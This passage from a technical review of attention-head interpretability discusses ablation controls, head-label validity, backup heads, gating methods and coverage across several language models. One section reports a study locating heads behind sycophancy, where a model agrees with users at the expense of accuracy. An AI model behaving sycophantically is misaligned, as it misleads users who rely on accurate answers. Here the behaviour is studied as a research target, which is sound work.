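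Luger and colleagues describe a clear case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a head that earlier work had found to attend from one line break to the previous one and help measure line width. In ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". These three behaviours account for most of the examples they looked at. The head's queries, keys and outputs also form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the differences are not just in how the tokens look to a human.

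Even in this case, the description is incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Neither the attention patterns nor the team's analysis of individual examples had revealed this limit.

### Whether the head is the right unit

If most heads have several roles, the head may be the wrong unit to count. *Beyond Components* (2025) analyses the weights inside individual heads and finds several independent directions, each with its own function. In one head, these functions include separating meanings and marking which person or thing is important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few for each input and can do without any combination of the others. The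 pieces in the attention layers have specific roles but typically span several heads. A head might therefore contain several units or only part of one.

Luger and colleagues also regard heads as a stand-in for better units that nobody yet knows how to find. They expect a good method would divide the line-width head into three. A survey of such units could report different prevalence figures for the same model, because both the total number of units and the number with each label would change.

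*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that a list of separate labels is too crude to show how heads are related. For example, a survey that labels heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small as induction heads misses a difference between them. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.5 needs only one matching token, whereas 5.1 mostly responds to a match of two or more. When they changed real examples so that only one token matched, 5.1's average attention to the induction target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

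Heads in the same layer still differ enough to be worth studying separately rather than as one unit. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of all 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B and found that most layers contain at least one pair with almost unrelated outputs. Some layers contain both heads that matter for long inputs and heads that are replaceable. These differences provide little evidence about whether each head has only one role.

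There is better evidence that some heads have a dominant role. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the complexity of each head's weights throughout training, then grouped the heads by the shape of the resulting curves. The groups matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. The labels therefore reflect more than the tests used to assign them, at least for broad types in a model with 16 heads. The match is less informative about heads that memorise common phrases, since that type includes every head that didn't qualify for another.

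A head may also have one general role that looks like several. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had found to select the answer to multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, it helps with other tasks, such as classifying sentiment and following a dialogue. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, while those of the line-width head form clusters. Features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year were all about years.

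Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, finding and copying content that the model is about to mention again. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and lack a description precise enough to test on the rest. A survey with separate detectors for answering questions and classifying sentiment might count this head as having more than one role, while a survey with one detector for the general behaviour would count it as having one.

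They propose testing heads like the line-width head more directly by building a separate head for each behaviour and checking whether these heads together reproduce the original's output. They had not yet done this for any head.

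## How often labelled heads fail causal tests

If a head is correctly labelled a name mover, the model should get more names wrong without it. Researchers can test such predictions directly by removing heads, which is called ablation.

### The matched-random control

Removing any group of heads can do some damage, so the researcher repeats the measurement with random heads. In a matched-random control, the random group has as many heads in each layer as the labelled group and shares none with it. Layers need matching because some are far more sensitive than others. The comparison gives a ratio:

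specificity = (accuracy lost without the labelled heads) ÷ (average accuracy lost without the random heads)

A ratio near 1 means that the labelled heads matter no more than their neighbours.

Researchers remove a head either by setting its output to zero or by replacing the output with its average over many inputs. Later layers may never have received a zero output in training, so the unusual input can cause part of the damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that using the average reduces that risk. However, the average leaves the constant part of the head's output in place.

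*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a clear positive result. Xu zeroed four first-layer heads in TS-51M, the small model trained to recall a code word, and accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. When four other heads in that layer were zeroed instead, accuracy was 85%. Zeroing all 16 gave 13%, so the first four heads account for almost everything the layer contributes to this task.

### Four tasks in three models

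In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu applied this test to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each task came with a guess about where useful heads should attend from the last position.

| Task | Example | Where the selected heads attend |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" (name movers) or "John" (S-Inhibition heads) |
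| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | "32" |
| Successor | "Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday" | the current token |
| Variable binding | "Anna lives in Paris. Mark lives in Rome. Anna lives in" | "Paris" |

For each guess, Xu took the five highest-scoring heads in each model and replaced their outputs with averages. The main measure was top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction is correct. Xu also removed each model's previous-token and induction heads to see whether these general types mattered more than the heads selected for the task.

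Xu sorts the results into five outcomes. In the examples, the numbers are changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect of removing the heads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | the largest loss of any group tried, and at least 3 times the control | greater-than heads in Pythia: −69, control 0 |
| Secondary cause | a loss of at least 3 times the control, but another group matters more | S-Inhibition heads in Pythia: −33, control −4.4, previous-token heads −82 |
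| Correlate | little or no loss, although the heads show the expected pattern | name movers in Pythia: +7, control +2.7 |
| Interferer | accuracy rises | variable-binding heads in Pythia: +37, control −7.6 |
| Null | about the same as the control, or less | successor heads in OLMoE: −2, control −21 |

The boundaries between the categories are looser than their definitions suggest. Pythia's name movers are only about one standard deviation from their control, which is close to a null result. Xu also lists OLMo's name movers as a partial secondary cause, although their ratio is 1.8. Xu acknowledges that the interferer category rests on one clear case.

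Removing the five heads that attend most selectively to the right city raises Pythia's accuracy on the variable-binding prompts from 49% to 86%. Removing any one of them raises it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five are first-token heads that attend to the city only secondarily, and Xu attributes the improvement to their main output competing with the computation the task needs. When Xu excluded first-token heads and removed the next five candidates, accuracy fell by 16 points.

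The same filter fails in OLMo, where all five variable-binding heads are first-token heads. Removing three of them individually lowers performance by 6, 10 and 17 points, while removing a fourth raises it by 13. Five replacements without the first-token label make almost no difference. A first-token label therefore doesn't predict whether a head helps, hinders or has no effect, and Xu recommends testing this by removing heads one at a time.

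### Six of fifteen

Five task-specific groups of heads in each of three models make fifteen tests. The table gives the change in accuracy without the selected heads, then the change in the control. The control is an average over ten random groups in the first four rows and a single figure for variable binding.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +7 / +2.7 | −17 / −9.6 | −18 / −0.5 (pass) |
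| S-Inhibition | −33 / −4.4 (pass) | −32 / −6.6 (pass) | +1 / −10.6 |
| Greater-than | −69 / 0 (pass) | −0.6 / 0 | −4.6 / 0 (pass) |
| Successor | −38 / −21.0 | −81 / −57.5 | −2 / −21.3 |
| Variable binding | +37 / −7.6 | −27 / +6.0 (pass) | −9 / about −6 |

A cell is marked "pass" if removing the heads lowers accuracy by at least one percentage point and by at least three times as much as the control does. If the control raises accuracy, its drop counts as zero. Six of the fifteen groups pass (own tally from Xu's results).

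The borderline case is the greater-than group in OLMo, whose loss of 0.6 points amounts to three prompts out of 500. Because the control lost nothing, this would be the seventh group to pass if there were no one-point minimum. With a ten-point minimum, only five groups would pass. The count depends less on the ratio, since the same six groups pass at any required ratio between 2 and 4.

Two groups pass in each model, but no group passes in all three. S-Inhibition heads matter in Pythia and OLMo, but in OLMoE removing them reduces accuracy less than removing their neighbours does. A researcher who had validated the label in Pythia and OLMo would have been wrong to assume that the heads play the same role in OLMoE.

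The 40% pass rate is not a reliable estimate for attention-head labels in general. One researcher chose the tasks, the models have about a billion active parameters each, and taking the top five heads produces a group even in a model where no head performs the labelled function. The fifteen results also aren't independent, because some heads appear in more than one group.

A failed causal test also doesn't show that the description of a head's attention pattern is wrong. Pythia's leading name mover attends selectively to the correct name, although removing it along with the next four does no harm. For Pythia's successor heads, however, the label itself is doubtful. The top candidate gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one, and it qualified because it gives less than 7% to the remaining tokens.

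Heads with very different labels can share a role. Pythia's five greater-than heads are an induction head (not the model's strongest), three first-token heads and one head that no detector in Xu's standard suite labels. Removing all five takes away most of the model's ability to do the greater-than task.

The general head types often mattered more than the heads selected for the task. In OLMoE, removing eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on successor sequences and 38 on variable binding, while removing the task-specific groups lowered it by 2 and 9. But removing the same eight heads raised accuracy on the indirect-object task by 26 points. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks. The evidence so far comes from three tasks in one model, and on the greater-than task the two groups differ by only 1.4 points, or seven prompts.

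### Tests on the behaviour the label names

Induction heads face an easier test because the task is induction itself. As described earlier, removing the heads above the 50× cutoff almost eliminates induction in all three models. The table adds Xu's matched-random control from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and shows the share of repeated pairs that each model completed.

| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
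|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0% | 1.30% |

The labels hold up well in Pythia and OLMo, where removing random heads did no harm. In OLMoE, removing induction heads did only 1.4 times as much harm as removing random heads, which Xu attributes to other heads in the same layers that contribute to induction. The difference was much larger on ordinary web text, at points where the next word had already appeared. There, removing OLMoE's induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads, and lowered the correct word's logit 13.5 times as much.

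Xu ran a similar test on GPT-2 124M with six heads chosen by the separate measure of specialisation. Removing them lowered accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while the control removal lowered it to 10.6%. Xu calls the effect about four times the control's, but the first drop is only 2.8 times the second (own calculation). Three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of those lowered it by at most 1 point.

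Elhelo and Geva tested labels derived from a head's weights, such as country to capital. They zeroed a relation's highest-scoring heads at the last position of the prompt and compared the loss with that from zeroing the same number of random heads. The country-to-capital result described earlier is one of 52 results, which cover five models and up to 11 relations in each. In the table, these results are counted by the same rule as in the tally above, and then by a stricter version with a ten-point minimum (own tally).

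| Model | Relations tested | Pass | Pass with a loss of at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Pythia 12B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11 | 9 | 5 |

Altogether, 46 of 52 pass, far more than in Xu's study. Results for the Llama models are weaker, and half of the 22 miss the ten-point minimum. Removing heads for the noun-to-pronoun relation left accuracy at 98% in both Llama-3.1 8B (35 heads removed) and the 70B model (154 removed). In the 8B model, removing 54 heads for English-to-Spanish translation raised accuracy from 94% to 97%.

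The two pass rates aren't directly comparable. Xu removed five heads, while Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150, or up to 250 in the largest model. Most of the heads Elhelo and Geva removed score below the 15% cutoff for a label. In Llama-3.1 8B, only two heads qualify as copying heads, but the test removed 150, about 15% of the model's heads. Their experiment is good evidence that the score ranks heads sensibly, but weaker evidence that the labelled heads alone are responsible for the effect.

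Their random heads also came from anywhere in the model, whereas the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to location. As a second control, Elhelo and Geva measured accuracy on unrelated tasks, which usually barely changed, with some exceptions. In GPT-2 XL, removing the heads that map objects to their categories (such as tiger to animal) lowered accuracy on that relation from 71% to 32%, but it also lowered accuracy on the control task from 71% to 41%, so most of the damage was not specific to that relation.

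### Influential heads that the scores miss

Surveys can also miss heads that matter. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-it to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Then they removed each of the 96 heads in six layers and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities.

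Head 7 in layer 30 was the most specific to sycophancy. It had not stood out on any of six measurements taken without ablation, including how concentrated its attention was, how much attention it paid to the persona description, and the size of its output. Jain and colleagues conclude that ablation and attention metrics provide different information.

The general point is sound, but the evidence about this head is less clear. Its specificity score, the effect of zeroing the head divided by the effect of replacing its output with an average, is between 13 and 23. The paper interprets a high score as a sign that the average can't replace what the head contributes. By the printed definition, however, a high score means that the average can replace most of it, because zeroing the head does much more damage than using the average. The head may therefore add much the same output every time. Zeroing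 it also disrupts warm agreement 2.34 times as much as the other two kinds, which is some separate evidence of a specific role. The effects of individual heads are small throughout the study, and removing the top ten together has at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer.

In a second training run of TS-51M, Xu used a measure of specialisation to pick out four heads in the last two layers, and zeroing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Xu then zeroed the four first-layer heads that had mattered in the first run but were not picked out this time, and accuracy fell to 25%. A survey that relied on the measure would have found only half of the important heads.

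### Removing the wrong thing

Ablation results depend on the code being correct. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the output matrix. The first 64 numbers in the list come from the first head, but after the multiplication every number mixes contributions from all 12 heads.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after this step, which removes a slice of the whole layer's output instead of one head. The paper compared this code with a corrected version on a copying task, in which the model is given four words and then the first three again. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model,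 the correlation was 0.001.

A matched-random control does not protect against this mistake, because the same code removes the random heads. The paper instead uses automatic checks that the intervention changes the chosen head's numbers and no others.

### Measures that hide an effect

Accuracy can also miss the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right, although it typically gives the correct word a probability of only about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowers that to about 29% on average (own calculation from the paper's log-probabilities), but accuracy doesn't change if the correct word is still the most likely. The paper therefore ranks heads by the log-probability of the correct answer, which is also informative on an arithmetic task where the model's accuracy is zero.

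The logit margin, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, has a similar advantage. In Xu's study, removing OLMo's greater-than heads lowered accuracy by 0.6 points but reduced the margin between later and earlier years from 5.0 to about 3.0. Removing OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads also reduced the margin, without reducing accuracy. Counting both sets of heads as passes would raise the tally from six to eight of fifteen.

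When a model's baseline is very low, such as OLMo's 1% in the induction test, removing heads only shows what matters on the rare occasions when the model succeeds. OLMo got 24 more answers right out of 2,000 after random heads were removed, and 19 fewer after the induction heads were removed (own calculation). The finding is still credible because the two changes went in opposite directions.

### Controls that change with the draw

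A single random group can be a misleading control because results vary widely between groups. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed a random group of heads from Pythia 1B as a control for the 11 heads above the 10× induction cutoff. Accuracy on the repeated pairs rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more random groups gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, averaging 8%.

Xu looked for particular heads that might explain the jump but found no consistent cause. OLMo's controls ranged only from 0.75% to 1.95%, while OLMoE's ranged from 3.85% to 15.6%. Xu recommends at least five draws whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

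Using ten random control groups instead of one changed some conclusions in the four-task study. For OLMo's S-Inhibition heads, the first random group raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the ratio infinite. Averaged over ten groups, the control lost 6.6 points and the ratio fell to 4.8. For Pythia's successor heads, the first control lost 3.4 points, giving a ratio of 11. Ten groups lost 21 points on average, with changes ranging from −73 to +1, and the ratio fell to 1.8. With single controls, seven of the fifteen labelled groups would have passed instead of six (own tally).

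Results from the random controls for successor heads vary so much because many of the selected heads are in the first layer, which processes the input for every later layer. Removing any five heads there can ruin the model, so a matched-random control can hardly show that the labelled five matter more than others. Drawing the random heads from other layers would make the labelled heads seem more important, but only because the model is more sensitive to removals in the first layer.

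Even with ten random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09 (own calculation), which requires the labelled heads to do more damage than all ten. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses 1,000 random groups, matched by layer. It selected the five most important heads on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100, so that a lucky choice on the first set would not carry over. The heads had an average effect of 0.412 on log-probability, compared with 0.051 for the control, and none of the 1,000 random groups had as large an effect.

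Five heads passed this strict test, but that doesn't show that they specialise in copying. Four of them are in the first two layers, and neither of the induction heads discussed earlier, 5.1 and 5.5, is among them. Removing the five heads also hurt arithmetic, and the extra harm to copying was not clearly larger than when random heads were removed (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker still in a repeat with 500 prompts (p = 0.274).

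The 1,000 draws require no extra computation because the paper averages effects it has already measured one head at a time. It never removes five heads together, so the averages leave out any effect the heads have on one another.

### Heads that compensate for each other

If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. But the model fails the task when both are removed. A sign of such backup is that removing both heads does more damage than the separate removals added together.

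The four code-word heads of TS-51M fit this description. Removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total, but removing all four together lowers it by 69 (own calculation). Three of the four would look unimportant in a test of single heads.

Xu classes Pythia's name movers as correlates because removing them raises accuracy by 7 points. Removing the S-Inhibition heads lowers accuracy by 33 points, so if the effects were additive, removing both groups would lower it by about 26. Accuracy instead falls by 53 points, and the model goes from favouring the right name to slightly favouring the wrong one. The name movers evidently do contribute once the S-Inhibition heads are gone, so the correlate label is accurate only when the rest of the model is intact.

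Jain and colleagues measured this kind of interaction for pairs of heads in Gemma. In layer 22, the separate effects of removing heads 3 and 9 add up to 0.018, while removing both has an effect of 0.032, as expected if each partly covers for the other. For heads 10 and 11 in the same layer, the separate effects add up to 0.019, but the joint effect is only 0.004. These two heads probably push the output in opposite directions and partly cancel out, since removing both does less damage than removing head 11 alone. The paper calls them mutual backups, but the joint effect of backups should be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

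Weight-based detectors can find backup heads without ablation. In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva identified 21 name-copying heads besides the three known name movers. Earlier work had recognised six of these as backups, which take over when the name movers are missing. All six might fail an ablation test on the intact model, even though the label correctly describes what they can do.

### Fitting a gate to every head

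Testing every combination of heads is impossible, since even 144 heads have more possible groups than anyone could run. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, let an optimiser search instead. They multiply each head's output by a gate G between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust all the gates together to minimise:

loss = −Σ log P(correct text | gates) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

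The first term rewards good predictions. In the second, σ⁻¹(G) increases with G, so a positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed. The push is weak enough that the first term overrides it for any head that affects the task.

Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once pushing them towards 1 and once towards 0. G⁺ is a head's gate after the first fit, and G⁻ is its gate after the second.

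| Role | Behaviour of the gate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | stays open under pressure to close | G⁻ |
| Interfering | stays closed under pressure to open | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | follows the pressure both ways | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

This method improves on a pass-or-fail test by giving interfering heads their own category and by scoring each head in a way that reflects what the other heads are doing at the time. It also doesn't require a list of head types, so it can find important heads that no survey has a detector for, although it doesn't show what those heads compute.

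In four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, 26% of heads were facilitating and 63% irrelevant on tests of syntax. On mathematics problems, 53% were facilitating and 39% irrelevant. Whether a correctly identified induction head counted as necessary would depend heavily on the task.

The roles also changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the fit on the same model with a different random seed. The table shows the share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were facilitating in ten fits.

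| Task | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

The two columns would both be about 26% if only one set of heads could do the syntax task. If each fit instead chose 26% of heads at random, almost none would appear in every fit and about 95% would appear in at least one (own calculation). The syntax result is nearer to the random case. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains many groups of heads that are each sufficient and overlap little. When two heads can replace each other, pressure to close gates tends to shut one of them, and which one may be random.

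Nam and colleagues also checked the facilitation scores against heads that had been linked to specific functions by patching, a causal method that copies a head's output from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. On puzzles that require continuing a pattern such as ABA with new words, patching identifies heads that represent the abstract pattern, "symbolic induction" heads that predict its next symbol, and retrieval heads that find the matching word. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, these heads had clearly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score from 20 fits, because a head that belongs to only one of several sufficient groups will look irrelevant in many fits.

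A variant of the method fits gates that preserve one skill while removing another. Nam and colleagues trained the gates on five tasks involving words, to keep the model's ability to learn from examples but remove its ability to follow written instructions. On a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to zero. Gates trained for the reverse aim cut accuracy with examples to zero, but they also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. On this task, the heads needed for following instructions appear to overlap with those needed for learning from examples.

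## How many heads no detector explains

Coverage is the share of a model's heads that receive at least one label. It does not measure how much of the model researchers understand, because a label can describe only a small part of what a head does, and the unclassified heads may matter more than the labelled ones. Two other measures address these gaps. Behavioural coverage is the share of the heads' behaviour that the labels describe. Causal coverage is the share of the heads' total effect on the model's predictions that comes from labelled heads.

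### Behavioural and causal coverage

The census of Mistral-7B is an example of behavioural coverage. Oskin's twelve operations account for 82.7% of the attention that doesn't go to sinks. Sinks take 60% of all attention, so the explained share of the total is 33% if sink attention counts as unexplained and 93% if it counts as explained (own calculation).

The 82.7% is high partly because the distance bands cover every nearby token, regardless of what the head does. Half of the non-sink attention goes to the current token and the 64 before it.

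Causal coverage depends on the task. Xu's four code-word heads in TS-51M account for 97% of the first layer's effect on recall, but only 5% of its effect on ordinary stories (own calculation), about as much as four control heads. On stories, zeroing the four code-word heads raises the model's loss from 1.71 to 1.82, while zeroing all 16 heads in the layer raises it to 3.96.

These percentages also don't add up across heads. If each of the four groups of four raised the loss by about 0.1, the total would be about 0.4, but removing all 16 raises it by 2.26. Most of the damage appears only when many heads are missing at once, so there is no obvious way to divide it among them.

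The result can also depend on how much of the model the test leaves running. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched five Pythia models for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that can do a task on their own. On a copying task, repeated searches found different circuits that did the same computation. Keeping all outgoing connections from the chosen components, instead of only those in the circuit, raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

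Of the six surveys in the table, the first, third, fourth and fifth give coverage in the usual sense, and the other two give behavioural coverage. None gives causal coverage for the whole model.

| Model | Detectors | Covered | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | four roles, with a significance test | 90.6% | heads |
| BERT-base | four shapes of attention map | 39–68% | attention maps, one per head and input |
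| GPT-2 XL | preset relations, such as country to capital | 20.8% | heads |
| GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B | descriptions by a language model | 62% | heads |
| GPT-2 124M | six attention patterns, tested on 30 heads | 19.4% | heads |
| Mistral-7B | twelve operations | 82.7% | attention outside sinks |

### Two surveys of BERT

Pande and colleagues found that, averaged over four language tasks, 9.4% of BERT's heads (13 or 14 out of 144) had none of their four roles. Much of the coverage comes from the delimiter detector, which labels 73% of heads. Only 17% of heads have another role without also being delimiter heads. Without the delimiter detector, coverage could be as low as 17%, depending on how many delimiter heads have a second role (own calculation). The last three layers would lose the most coverage, since delimiter heads are often the only labelled heads there.

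An earlier survey left far more unexplained. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, treated each attention pattern as a picture. They sorted about 400 pictures by hand into five classes:

- vertical stripes, mostly from attention to BERT's special markers
- diagonals, from attention to the previous or next token
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, from attention within a sentence
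- "heterogeneous", for everything else.

They then trained an image classifier on these examples and ran it on up to 1,000 inputs from each of seven tasks. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, to 61% on QQP, a similar test for pairs of questions.

The two surveys used the same architecture but different weights, because Pande and colleagues trained their own copy of BERT. More importantly, Pande and colleagues averaged each head's score over 1,000 inputs, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues classified every input separately. Suppose a head has a delimiter score of 10 on 40% of inputs and 1 on the rest. Its average is 4.6, above the cutoff of 3, so it counts as explained even if 60% of its attention maps are heterogeneous (own calculation).

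The lists of types differ too. Pande and colleagues have a detector for grammatical relations, but the four named shapes include nothing similar, so some of the syntactic heads it finds probably produce heterogeneous maps. Kovaleva and colleagues suspected that the heterogeneous maps were the most likely to reflect linguistic structure. They presented the 32% to 61% as an upper limit on the share of heads that might reflect such structure, not as a count of heads without a role.

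### Asking a language model to describe each head

In GPT-2 XL, Elhelo and Geva found that 250 of the 1,200 heads (21%) implement at least one of their preset relations. The relations produced 435 labels (own tally), so many of them fall on the same heads. To find functions missing from their list, they also built a pipeline that starts from the head:

1. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how much the head's value and output matrices lengthen or shorten the token's vector. If e is the vector and W is the product of the two matrices, the score is ‖eW‖ ÷ ‖e‖. Keep the 30 tokens with the highest scores.
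2. For each of these, list the five tokens that the head would promote most if it attended to it.
3. Give the 30 lists to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and ask for a short description of the clearest pattern, or the word "Unclear" if there is none.

One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "weeks" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". GPT-4o described this pattern as extending periods of time. A head in GPT-2 XL maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship". No preset relation covers either head.

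GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The preset relations label at most 455 of them, or 20%, not counting relations that a head suppresses (own tally). Elhelo and Geva report only a combined figure for GPT-4o's descriptions, but at least 30% of GPT-2 XL's heads must have received one, even if every head in Pythia 6.9B did (own calculation).

Some of the increase comes from patterns that people can't see. Five graduate students checked 272 heads, counting a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 lists. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't find. When the students saw a pattern, GPT-4o had also described one 95% of the time, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

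Together, these figures imply that the students saw a pattern in about half of the heads, and that GPT-4o described a pattern in about a third of the heads where they saw none (own calculation). Coverage by human judgement is therefore closer to 50% than to 62%. Elhelo and Geva also introduced a smaller error in the opposite direction by counting any reply containing the letters "clear" as finding no pattern, which would exclude descriptions containing "clear pattern" or "nuclear".

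Elhelo and Geva didn't repeat their random-matrix control for this pipeline. That control would help interpret even the 50%, because GPT-4o or a student might also see a pattern in a random matrix's outputs.

The descriptions also cover little of what a head can do, since 30 tokens are less than 0.1% of the vocabulary. GPT-4o might have described many heads differently if it had seen other examples. When Elhelo and Geva instead took the highest-scoring pairs of tokens in GPT-2 XL, the two selections had an average overlap of only 0.01, where 1 would mean identical sets.

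### Coverage limited by the number of heads tested

Xu reports that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in GPT-2 124M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, and treats this share as roughly constant within a model family. However, Xu tested only the heads that ranked highest on a separate measure of specialisation, which were the top 30 of 144 in the two smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in the largest. Both selections are 20.8% of the model's heads, so the reported share could not have exceeded 20.8% in any model. The share of tested heads that received a label ranged from 93% in GPT-2 124M to 81% in Pythia 410M.

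Xu has better evidence in the specialisation measure itself, which levels off after the top 16% to 21% of heads in each model. But this shows how many heads score highly on that measure, not how many the detectors can label.

The same detectors label many more heads when Xu applies them to the whole model. In GPT-2 124M, 29 heads (20% of the total) are first-token heads. None of them is among the top 30, so adding them to the 28 labelled heads there gives a coverage of at least 40%, twice the reported share (own calculation). Xu lists Pythia 410M among the models where at least 70% of heads are first-token heads. That figure is approximate, since the list also includes Pythia 1B at 58%, but coverage in Pythia 410M is clearly far above 17%.

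The top-ranked heads are also easier to label than the rest. In Pythia 410M, 5 of the top 50 heads had no label, compared with 10 of the next 30 (own calculation from Xu's percentages). The share of highly specialised heads that get a label is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the model.

Combining different kinds of detectors can also raise coverage. Balogh's attention-based tests label 30 heads in GPT-2 small, and Elhelo and Geva's weight-based score identifies 24 name-copying heads in the same model. Together they cover between 21% and 38% of its heads, depending on how many heads both methods identify (own calculation).

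### Clustering without preset types

Another approach is to group similar attention patterns without deciding on types in advance. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) did this for StarCoder2, a family of code models with 720, 1,152 or 1,920 heads. The inputs were 256-token pieces of Java programs with a gap for the model to fill.

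A neural network was trained to reconstruct images of attention patterns with half of the area hidden, which required it to learn which shapes are common. It then summarised each pattern as 512 numbers. These were compressed to eight, and similar patterns were grouped separately for each head. The data included about 110,000 patterns per head from eleven tasks, one of which used random tokens instead of code.

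This approach found shapes that a list of known types would have missed. For example, some heads produce squares with strong diagonals, repeated at various sizes, which Katzy and colleagues had not seen documented before. The squares didn't appear with random tokens, so a survey using only random tokens would have missed them even with a detector for them. The number of clusters also shows how varied a head's attention is. Most heads in the smallest model had only a few clusters, while many heads in the later layers of the middle-sized model had a wide variety.

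The clusters also helped find heads that affect the model's answers. A classifier given only the cluster of each head's pattern predicted whether the model had filled the gap correctly with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task (guessing would give 50%). Katzy and colleagues then removed the heads that most influenced the classifier. Removing a few corrected some errors, but removing too many made the model fail completely. Removing the same number of random heads caused a more gradual decline.

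The largest improvement was 271 extra correct answers in 2,000 attempts to predict the end of a line. Half of the attempts were cases the model had originally got wrong, so the improvement would be smaller for a model that already gets most cases right.

The main drawback of this approach is that it doesn't give prevalence figures, because Katzy and colleagues clustered each head separately and nothing links a cluster in one head to a similar cluster in another. The method can also put similar shapes into different clusters, as it did with squares of different sizes. A shared set of clusters might be possible, since a network trained on one of the three models could reconstruct another model's patterns with errors only 7% to 40% higher than those of a network trained on that other model (own calculation).

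Interpreting the clusters still takes human judgement. Katzy and colleagues compare one shape, with most attention on the preceding few tokens, to an induction head, though it better fits the definition of a local head used in most surveys. The clustering algorithm can also leave unusual patterns outside every cluster, so this approach may also have an unclassified remainder.

### Why a head has no label

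There are at least six reasons why a head might remain unclassified, and more than one may apply to the same head.

| Reason | Test | Can the test rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The suite has no detector for its type | Add a detector and compare its scores with chance | No, other types may still be missing |
| The inputs don't trigger its behaviour | Run the detectors on more varied text | Only for the text tried |
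| Its output doesn't translate into tokens | Interpret the output in another way | Only for the methods tried |
| Its score is just below the cutoff | Lower the cutoff and compare with chance | Yes |
| It is inactive | Measure its output and remove it | Only for the text tried |
| Several heads share the computation | Study the heads as a group | No, there is no standard test |

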